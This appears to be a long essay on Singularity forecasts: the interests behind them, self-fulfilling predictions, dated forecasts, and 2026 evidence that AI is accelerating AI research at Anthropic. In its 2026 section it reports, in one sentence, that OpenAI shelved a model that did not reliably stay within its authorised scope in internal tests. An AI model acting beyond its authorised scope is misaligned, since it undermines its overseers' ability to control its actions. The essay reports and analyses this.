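O'Sullivan argues that effective altruists paid for research centres and encouraged people to take government jobs, and that Britain's AI taskforce included members with links to the movement. This helps to explain why officials listen to certain experts, but it doesn't explain Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. O'Sullivan is also imprecise in crediting von Neumann with the idea of machines that improve their own design, which Ulam's recollection doesn't mention.

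### Sorting futurists by their interests

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who writes about the damage that algorithms do, made an earlier attempt to connect forecasts with interests. She announced her essay "Know Thy Futurist", published by Boston Review, on her blog on 4 October 2017. In it she sorts futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they worry about the future:

| Group | Her examples | What she thinks they want |
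|---|---|---|
| Believe and are hopeful | Kurzweil, seasteaders | More wealth and an escape from death |
| Believe and are worried | Yudkowsky's followers, some effective altruists, perhaps Musk | Mostly to prevent suffering, though Musk "always has something to sell" |
| Don't discuss it and are hopeful | Paid conference speakers, corporate futurists | Fees, fame and rich patrons |
| Don't believe and are worried | O'Neil herself | Fair treatment for people whom algorithms already judge |

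O'Neil admits that the scheme is unscientific. She wants readers to understand the motives of the people competing to choose the future that society should work towards. She writes that her own group worries about software that rejects job applicants or leads judges to give longer sentences.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied with *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He mainly objects that O'Neil describes the sex, race and wealth of each group but never argues that a singularity will or won't happen. He adds that her examples of singularity technology, such as medical breakthroughs, have little to do with the Singularity, and that all five of her worries are about biased algorithms.

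Alexander also denies that the groups are enemies. People interested mainly in superintelligence organised the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, but they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias, and the participants signed principles that covered both subjects. He compares O'Neil's division to separating climate scientists who study drowned cities from those who study hurricanes. He most harshly criticises her remark that the average person would see no difference between a singularity and a world where software already puts them on the losing side. He replies that the average person will notice if the Singularity goes badly, because it will kill them.

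Alexander illustrates his complaint with *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century* (1733), a novel by the Irish clergyman Samuel Madden. It consists of letters from a future in which technology has not advanced at all, and the letter-writers care most about how bad Catholics still are.

Alexander is right that O'Neil gives no reason to doubt the Singularity, and her remark about the average person is indefensible as a claim about what a singularity would be like. But he exaggerates when he portrays her as arguing that a group is wrong because its members are white men. She said she was writing about motives and influence, and people can study those without first settling what will happen. Alexander's own definition of the Singularity is also poor, because it requires technology to advance at a nearly infinite rate.

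*Defense against discourse*, a response on the forum LessWrong, defends O'Neil even though the forum's readers mostly belong to her second group. Like Cegłowski, it argues that people who can't judge an argument should look at who is making it. Its main example is OpenAI, which presented itself as an answer to the dangers of AI. According to the post, the company then adopted a mission that nearly every credible argument about those dangers implied was exactly wrong, so anyone who had used the arguments to predict its actions would have been badly mistaken. The post concludes that people who want to be trusted should send "costly signals", meaning actions that wouldn't be worth taking for someone who didn't mean what they said.

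### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The events of 2026 can be checked for such signals. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed only to the first step and that Altman had promised to match it. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed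 within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in September; Sherwood News had reported just over $20 billion for 2025.

If the prediction is mainly a way of gaining money and power, we would expect its promoters to issue warnings when doing so does them little harm, and to drop commitments that start to hurt them. Anthropic's conduct fits this quite well. It gave up a promise that restricted only itself, then proposed a slowdown that would restrict everyone. The only step it took alone was to give evaluators access, which need not slow it down. A joint slowdown might also help the leading companies keep their lead.

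If Amodei sincerely thinks that an intelligence explosion is possible and dangerous, he might have done the same. A company that stops alone leaves the research to rivals who may be less careful, so it has reason to prefer a joint agreement. Anthropic's behaviour is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. The employees' appeal is also hard to interpret. Many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, but they risk little by signing if they don't expect one.

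Shelving a finished model costs more than signing an appeal, but it is still weak evidence that a company sincerely fears disaster if the decision also makes commercial sense. A company that cared only about profit might shelve a model that doesn't follow its instructions, because releasing it could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose, for illustration, that such a company would shelve the model 60% of the time, and a company that sincerely feared disaster would do so 90% of the time. Someone who started out thinking the two motives equally likely should then raise the chance of sincerity from 50% to only 60%.

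Growing revenue raises a problem for O'Sullivan's argument that companies needed the story of superintelligence because they hadn't shown that they could support themselves. If that were the main reason, they should need the story less as their sales grow. Yet Altman announced in July that the Singularity had arrived, when OpenAI's revenue was higher than ever. O'Sullivan could answer that revenue isn't profit, and that companies can't raise hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres by promising only small improvements to office software.

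Those who think AI progress is speeding up would expect sales, investment and alarm to rise together. In a pure bubble, investment and alarm could also rise, but sales should fall behind. Revenue growth is therefore some evidence that the systems are useful, though useful systems don't have to lead to an intelligence explosion.

### What would count against the self-interest thesis

O'Sullivan treats promises of abundance as marketing, warnings of extinction as a bid for authority, and the companies' safety teams as "moral cover". But if the companies had said nothing about danger, a critic could have accused them of hiding it, as tobacco companies hid the dangers of smoking. If a thesis fits whatever executives say, their statements can't support it. If a warning makes the thesis more likely, silence has to make it less likely, so a critic can't count both in its favour.

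The thesis can fail if critics say in advance who benefits, how, and what they expect to see. Each of the four benefits suggests a test:

- Investment: companies that predict superintelligence should raise more money than companies with similar products and sales that don't.
- Regulation: warnings of catastrophe should lead to weaker rules for AI companies. In California they led to a 2024 bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety, which warns of extinction, helped to write it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.
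- Attention: people who hear about extinction should care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.
- Authority: governments should consult people who warn about superintelligence more often than equally qualified people who don't.

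The California bill suggests that companies do protect their interests, but also that the warnings threatened those interests. The survey experiments count against the claim about attention, at least for the general public. They don't measure how officials spend their time or how foundations spend their money, which is O'Sullivan's main complaint. The other two tests would need comparisons that neither he nor Gebru and Torres have made.

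Sceptics of the Singularity have interests too. O'Neil wrote that her group had "no money and not much influence", but the blog post that announced her article, mathbabe's *Essays* (2017), also linked to her latest Bloomberg column. She had founded a company that audits algorithms, which gains customers when people worry about bias in existing software. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) ask policymakers to concentrate on accountability and not on AGI. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability. DAIR also depends on funders who want research on present harms.

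These sums are tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue, so the temptation is probably smaller. But academics and campaigners also compete for grants, jobs and public attention, and a critic who has spent years calling superintelligence a fantasy would be embarrassed to be wrong.

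## Predictions that help bring themselves about

People who promote AI may believe their predictions or only profit from them, but either way the predictions can change what happens. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example in 1948, and Joly repeats it in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*. A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief like this, which becomes true because people act on it.

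A forecast that can help bring itself about is harder to separate from an ideology. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of building some machine by 2035 with ordinary funding and a 40% chance with lavish funding, and investors pay for lavish funding only if the leading forecaster puts the chance above 30%. She would be right whether she said 20% or 40%, because her forecast determines the funding. To choose between the two figures, she would have to decide which future to encourage.

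### From promise to requirement

Sociologists of expectations study what people do with claims about future technology. Harro van Lente helped develop the field and co-wrote its best-known overview, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before anyone has a product to sell, because investors must keep paying for something that nobody has shown to be useful.

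In van Lente (2000), in *Forceful Futures*, the process runs "from promise to requirement". Joly describes a similar sequence, and together they suggest four steps:

1. Someone makes a promise. Joly sums up its form as "You have a problem and I have the solution". Promoters also dismiss other solutions. In the 1980s, molecular biologists promised that genetically modified crops would end world hunger, and described ordinary plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left.
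2. The promise attracts money and people. Scientists who want grants start to describe their own work in its terms.
3. The promise becomes a requirement. Once enough laboratories and companies plan around it, each has to deliver its part or fall behind.
4. Dissent grows costly. Nobody has developed the alternatives, so they look weak, and critics now have to argue against existing jobs and factories. Joly quotes an American official who said in 2004 that it would be "unethical" to try to halt progress in nanotechnology, given all the good it might do.

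Technologies also improve as people use them, so the option that gets early funding may end up the best one available even if another would have been better. Joly thinks this happened in agriculture, where research on modified crops crowded out work on ecological methods.

### Moore's law as a timetable

The chip industry followed these steps with unusual success. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. According to the Computer History Museum, he first wrote this up as an internal document meant to encourage customers to use the newest chips in their computers, so the prediction began partly as sales material. The museum's *1965* recounts that in 1975 he slowed the predicted rate to a doubling every two years.

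Chip makers needed a shared target because none of them makes a chip alone. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes an industry of equipment makers, universities and manufacturers that depend on one another but don't fully know one another's plans. A machine that prints finer circuits is little use if the chemicals it needs arrive two years later. With a shared target date, each company can prepare its part and expect the others to be ready.

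From 1992, American companies set out the dates in a national roadmap. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) explains that hundreds of scientists and engineers worked out what each part of the industry would have to achieve over the next fifteen years. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan reports that Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998 and that the roadmap continued until 2016. Mollick (2006) argues that foreign competition turned Moore's law into an accepted fact. A company that planned for slower progress had to worry that its foreign rivals would keep to the faster pace.

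Part of Kurzweil's best evidence for a law of accelerating returns is therefore a record of people meeting deadlines they had set themselves. But the deadlines can't fully explain the progress. The technology magazine Bits&Chips argues that costs fell because of the technology itself, and that Soviet engineers cut off from the West would have achieved the same reductions, though perhaps at a different pace. It notes that solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have followed similar curves. This seems right about the direction of progress, but the roadmap probably had more influence on its speed and regularity.

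Physics still limited what planning could achieve. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, so chips ran faster without getting much hotter. By the mid-2000s, they couldn't lower it much further, because too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. Chip makers started to put several processors on each chip instead. With the same habit of planning ahead, these companies kept hitting their targets for transistor counts but missed their targets for speed.

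### Deep hype

The promise of machines that match or surpass people has clearly reached the second step and has begun the third. In April 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion, then the largest private funding round for a technology company, even though researchers didn't agree on what AGI was. The Stargate project, a $500 billion plan for data centres that President Trump endorsed, looks more like a requirement, because its supporters say the country needs it to stay competitive.

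Both examples come from *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). Ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon find out whether a product works. "Deep hype" relies on promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nobody can check them now and the excitement can last for decades. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four concern what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

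Promoters can use this vagueness to tell different audiences different things. Joly noticed this in biotechnology, where the same people told investors that a technique was revolutionary and told worried citizens that farmers had been doing much the same for centuries. Belsunces Gonçalves finds something similar in Altman, who has predicted that the price of many goods will fall dramatically but has also said that after AGI the world will go on "in mostly the same way".

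The paper is less convincing when it says that AGI, like nuclear fusion, always stays just out of reach. Some forecasters have not pushed back their dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Kurzweil has stuck to 2029. The paper also says that timelines often reflect funding cycles, but it doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds.

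The fourth step is far from complete. Andreessen has called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", which is the nanotechnology official's argument in stronger words. Yet in 2026 many employees of AI companies felt able to call for a slower pace.

### Racing to be first

Vinge expected people to compete for superhuman machines because they had so much to gain. Fisher and Severini add that believing a decisive breakthrough is coming anyway also creates competition, because a company that believes this will think that holding back only lets somebody else get there first. They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

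OpenAI's origins fit this account. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December.

A race can start without a real rival. Physicists who had fled Europe urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would have one first. Germany never came close, but that fear helped to produce the American bomb by 1945.

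In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land and his circle at the University of Warwick used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that makes itself real. Their idea goes further than Merton's because a hyperstition can start as something openly made up, such as the "cyberspace" of William Gibson's novels, which later inspired programmers.

### How stories of catastrophe enter policy

Frightening predictions can also influence politics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, traced how some of them did. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. The following year, Bengio became chair of a group working on the EU's code of practice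 for general-purpose AI. California's bill on large models, which the Center helped to write, was meant to reduce harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Fisher and Severini describe an even quicker response. Less than two weeks after the statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for new AI initiatives and presented the warning as the view of the scientists and experts, although experts disagreed.

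The Karlsruhe study is mainly a review of academic papers. Bareis and colleagues narrowed 233 results from a September 2024 search to 81 peer-reviewed papers, and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined the dangerous kind of AI by its consciousness, and one supposed that machines would develop motives once they became aware of their own mortality. Few considered who would own the machines and the infrastructure they run on.

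These are good reasons to distrust some of the papers, but the review doesn't establish that the papers influenced politicians. Von der Leyen repeated a public statement, not a journal article. Bareis and colleagues also say that stories of catastrophe are creating political "lock-in", although California's governor vetoed the bill. They oddly include Andreessen among those who helped bring fears of extinction into American policymaking, though he has campaigned against acting on those fears.

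### Promises that failed

Belief in a technology can lead people to work on it, but can't guarantee that they succeed. In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a UN conference in Geneva that people would learn to control nuclear fusion within two decades. Governments have since spent billions on it, but more than seventy years later nobody sells electricity from fusion. In December 2022, an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released.

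Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observes that when a promised technology fails, its promoters blame a lack of money, too much regulation or an unprepared society. Supporters of fusion say that governments never paid enough, and they have a case, because American spending fell far short of what planners had proposed in 1976. But if promoters can blame every failure on a lack of money, no failure will count as evidence against the promise.

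The AI programmes of the 1980s are an even closer comparison. In 1982, Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that they were falling behind. The United States responded with a programme called Strategic Computing, which cost about a billion dollars over ten years, and Britain started its own. The promise attracted money and set off an international race, but the Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the machines. Its logic-based methods couldn't cope with ordinary language.

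But a missed date doesn't prove that something is impossible. Chatbots now hold conversations and translate between languages, though engineers built them with quite different methods. Regulators have approved several gene therapies since Joly called gene therapy a failure.

In the economists' model of an intelligence explosion, belief can increase R, the amount of research, because investors pay for more of it. Belief has no such direct effect on r, which measures how much software improves in return. Suppose belief leads to ten times as much cumulative research. If r is 2, software becomes a hundred times better, but if r is 0.5, only about three times better. Investors who believed in an explosion could therefore spend enormous sums without bringing one about.

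AI companies have an advantage over fusion researchers because, like chip makers, they can sell each improvement and use the money to pay for the next. A fusion company has no electricity to sell until its reactor works.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Merton also described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people act on it. In the 1990s, experts warned that many computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 because their programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Many people decided that the experts had exaggerated. That may be partly true, since some countries that did much less also had few problems, but the repairs make it impossible to be sure.

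A public warning can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for people's reactions. The economist Herbert Simon proved this for election forecasts in 1954, provided that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the vote. The same reasoning applies to disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening without a warning, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads people to take precautions that lower the chance by half a point. A forecast of 40% would be too high, because people would reduce the risk to 20%. A forecast of about 27% would be accurate, because the precautions it prompted would reduce the risk to about 27%.

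Most people who warn about an intelligence explosion hope that listeners will be cautious and so prove them wrong. But anyone who says that a machine could take over the world is also saying that it would be extremely powerful, and some listeners will want it. Altman has said that Yudkowsky helped inspire OpenAI. Listeners are more likely to be cautious if they think they can stop their rivals as well as themselves.

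### What critics and defenders should do

Showing that belief in the prediction drives investment does little to discredit it, because the investment makes it more likely to come true. Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI is "not technically feasible" but also that stories about it help bring such technologies into being. If AGI isn't feasible, the stories can lead people to waste money and can distort politics, but they can't produce AGI. Critics do better to challenge the claim that AGI is inevitable, since people who stop believing this may also stop racing to build it.

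Sceptics can fulfil their own predictions too. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had achieved much less than its promoters had promised. Funding for AI research in Britain then fell sharply. The cuts helped to slow progress there in the following years, which fitted his pessimism.

Defenders who want people to heed the prediction should say what it depends on, as Chalmers did with his defeaters. It would also help to state in advance what they expect to happen if governments act and if they don't. Otherwise a successful warning will look like a false alarm, as the Y2K warnings did to many people in January 2000. Defenders should be especially careful about saying that the first country to build a superintelligence will dominate the rest, because a government that believes them may decide to build one.

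## Whether the claim can be tested

Critics who call the Singularity an article of faith often add that nobody could ever prove it wrong. That is true of the claim that a Singularity will happen some day, because believers can always wait longer. A single Singularity would refute the claim that there will never be one, but nothing could ever confirm that claim. Both sides have to add a date or a condition before anyone can check what they say. Different versions of the idea, such as accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, also need different tests.

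### What would count against each version

Accelerating change is the easiest to test, if the forecaster names a quantity in advance. Kurzweil named computer speed per dollar, which in 2001 he thought was doubling every year and would soon double even faster. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, measured a very similar quantity for 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Companies use these chips to train AI models. Speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Computing became far cheaper, but more slowly than at Kurzweil's rate for 2001, so this evidence counts against his prediction that the doubling would speed up.

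Nobody can test his larger claim that intelligence will fill the universe, since he doesn't say when.

The strong event horizon claim is that people can't predict anything that happens after machines surpass them. One good forecast would refute it, but only once such machines exist. A weaker version, that forecasting gets harder as machines do more of the inventing, can be tested now. Every year, researchers could ask forecasters similar questions about, for example, prices, elections and new drugs twelve months ahead, and score the answers. If accuracy held steady while AI took over more research, the weaker claim would lose much of its support. In 1993 Vinge suggested other signs, such as machines taking over higher-level jobs and radical ideas spreading faster. Ordinary progress could produce both, so they are weak evidence for an event horizon.

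The intelligence explosion hypothesis is conditional, so a government ban on automated AI research would leave it untested rather than refute it. The hypothesis would be in doubt if AI systems did most of the research for several years, with plenty of chips and money, and progress still slowed down. A defender could blame one of Chalmers's defeaters, but would have to say which one and show that it had caused the slowdown. Otherwise the words "absent defeaters" would protect the hypothesis from any evidence.

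### Dated predictions

Several well-known forecasts have already come due:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Thought reaches its limit in 1921, or in about 2025 | Wrong on both dates |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before the end of the century | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Wrong on most readings |
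| Vinge, 1993 | He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Right so far about 2005, open about 2030 |
| Kurzweil | Machines reach human level by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity comes in 2045 | Open |

Some of these misses are more serious than others. Good said only that his prediction was more likely than not to come true, and someone who gives a prediction a 55% chance should expect to be wrong nearly half the time. Adams was much more certain. As Fisher and Severini recount, he started from how often coal extraction doubled, turned this into a general law of acceleration in 1904, and later applied the law to thought.

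Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. A sympathetic judge could say that companies already had the means by then, because their chips and training methods only needed more work. But almost any large stock of computers might count as "means" by that standard, so a sceptical judge would say he was wrong.

Kurzweil's 2029 prediction is easier to test because he made a bet on part of it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him, under agreed rules, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings have to place it at least level with two of the people. This is much harder than most published tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73%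 of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes.

There are no agreed rules for judging Kurzweil's prediction for 2045, and nobody knows how to measure the millionfold increase in intelligence he expects by then, so people could still disagree after that date about whether he was right.

### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil's earlier predictions give some idea of how far to trust his later ones. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009 and later. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, marking 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. By his grading, 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

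Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published the results in 2013. The predictions were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered a good record for forecasts ten years ahead. He repeated the exercise for 2019, dividing Kurzweil's text into 105 statements for 34 volunteers to grade. They judged more than half of the statements clearly false. For example, Kurzweil had expected people to routinely use virtual reality displays in their glasses and contact lenses.

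Some of the gap between 86% and about half comes from generous marking. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as correct partly because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their shirts. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complained in 2010 that such wording was too slippery to grade.

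Even the volunteers' scores are hard to interpret. Many of the statements follow from a single idea, that computers would get smaller and cheaper, so they can't count as 105 separate successes or failures. Nobody asked a hundred other engineers in 1999 to describe 2019, so we can't tell whether Kurzweil did better than his peers would have. His record suggests that he is good at seeing where computing is going but too optimistic about how soon people will change their habits. His 2029 prediction is mainly about what machines can do, while his 2045 prediction also depends on people accepting brain implants, so it deserves less trust.

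### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion eighteen years later, but it could only play chess. Hofstadter expected too much intelligence from a chess program, so his mistake hardly supports the Singularity.

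Without a date, a prediction that something won't happen is as hard to test as a prediction that it will. Carrico's denial has this problem because it says only "any time soon", but Kapor's will be proved right or wrong by the end of 2029.

The fairest comparison of forecasts uses probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

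The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the specialists about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The result shows that careful, well-informed people with no stake in the Singularity can badly underestimate AI, although one question proves little, and cautious forecasters will sometimes give a low probability to an event that happens.

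Proponents such as Good, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted transformations too early, while sceptics have more often expected particular abilities to arrive later than they did. Both errors can occur at once if machines acquire abilities quickly but change society slowly.

### Are expert surveys independent evidence?

Defenders often answer doubts about individual forecasters by pointing to surveys. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relies on a poll that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2040.

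Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. About 68% of those who replied had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence. People who travel to a conference on general AI probably think it is more likely than their colleagues do. The results are consistent with this, though the difference is modest. Attendees of the general AI meetings gave a median year of 2040, while the 100 most cited researchers in the field gave 2050. However, only 29 of those 100 replied, and the others may have thought the question silly.

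Later surveys had better samples. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. But the answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents were asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task, and their median answer was 2047. Others were asked the same about machines being able to take over every occupation, and their median answer was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The median answer to the first question had also changed, from 2060 a year earlier.

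Surveys also seem more informative than they are because experts influence one another. They read the same papers and see the same demonstrations, and some have read Bostrom. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents provide only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is just 0.1, the 170 people in Bostrom's poll are equivalent to about 9.5 independent respondents, and the 2,778 in the later one, about sixteen times as many, are equivalent to about 10.

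The surveys show that researchers commonly expect human-level AI this century, so it is not a fringe belief. They are poor evidence for when it will arrive, and worse evidence for an intelligence explosion, because few respondents have measured the feedback on which an explosion depends.

### How much of the research AI does

Several people tried to measure that feedback in 2026. The simplest approach is to ask how much AI research AI systems already do. Anthropic publishes an index based on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, where AI "leads", agents carry out most of a task after a general instruction, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Anthropic put the share of its AI research at this level at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) adds that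 more than 90% of the work had reached at least the fourth level, where AI does large pieces under close direction. Anthropic found no part of the work that Claude did entirely alone.

The company made these ratings with its own models, which might overrate work done by models. The index also counts tasks regardless of their importance. An agent that runs a thousand routine experiments could greatly raise the share while a person still supplies every important idea. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average can also hide a single line of research in which AI already does everything.

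People still slow the process down. About 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at any one time in August, but Claude's sessions spent around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

A comment on a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR (a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models), explains why more output need not mean more progress. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects. If the amount of code rises far more than that, either the proportions aren't fixed or much of the extra code has little value. Another comment describes a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

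### How fast Anthropic is moving

The pace of progress is a more direct measure than the amount of work. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed at which the company's models improve. In August the company said publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of the statement, which METR saw, was more tentative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, and that METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. In September the company still reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

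The novelist Ramez Naam, who in 2014 saw no movement towards general AI, titled a September essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" He was right to ask, since an explosion ought to show up in results. He read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat, which is evidence against a strong feedback loop at that company. But outsiders mostly see finished models, and a company's best models may help its own researchers for months before anyone else can use them.

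For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from three unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

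The main public evidence is a chart of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. From October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest unreleased models were included, and that someone who saw only public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

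The estimate depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The scale is also a problem, as with Elo ratings in chess, because gaining twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if points near the top of the index are worth as much as those lower down.

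METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. They tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would therefore have risen by about a fifth without AI. They think other causes were probably important in late 2025.

Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is compatible with a doubling overall, which would happen if AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged. But the figure of 12 came from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use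 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at estimating their effect. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

Other people can't check METR's assessment, and this is its most serious limit. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is a good one if the acceleration is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for such work, though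 NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies give it access to their models and that its team disagreed about some of the findings.

METR's researchers had not expected this result, which makes it less likely that they set out to confirm a belief they already held. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

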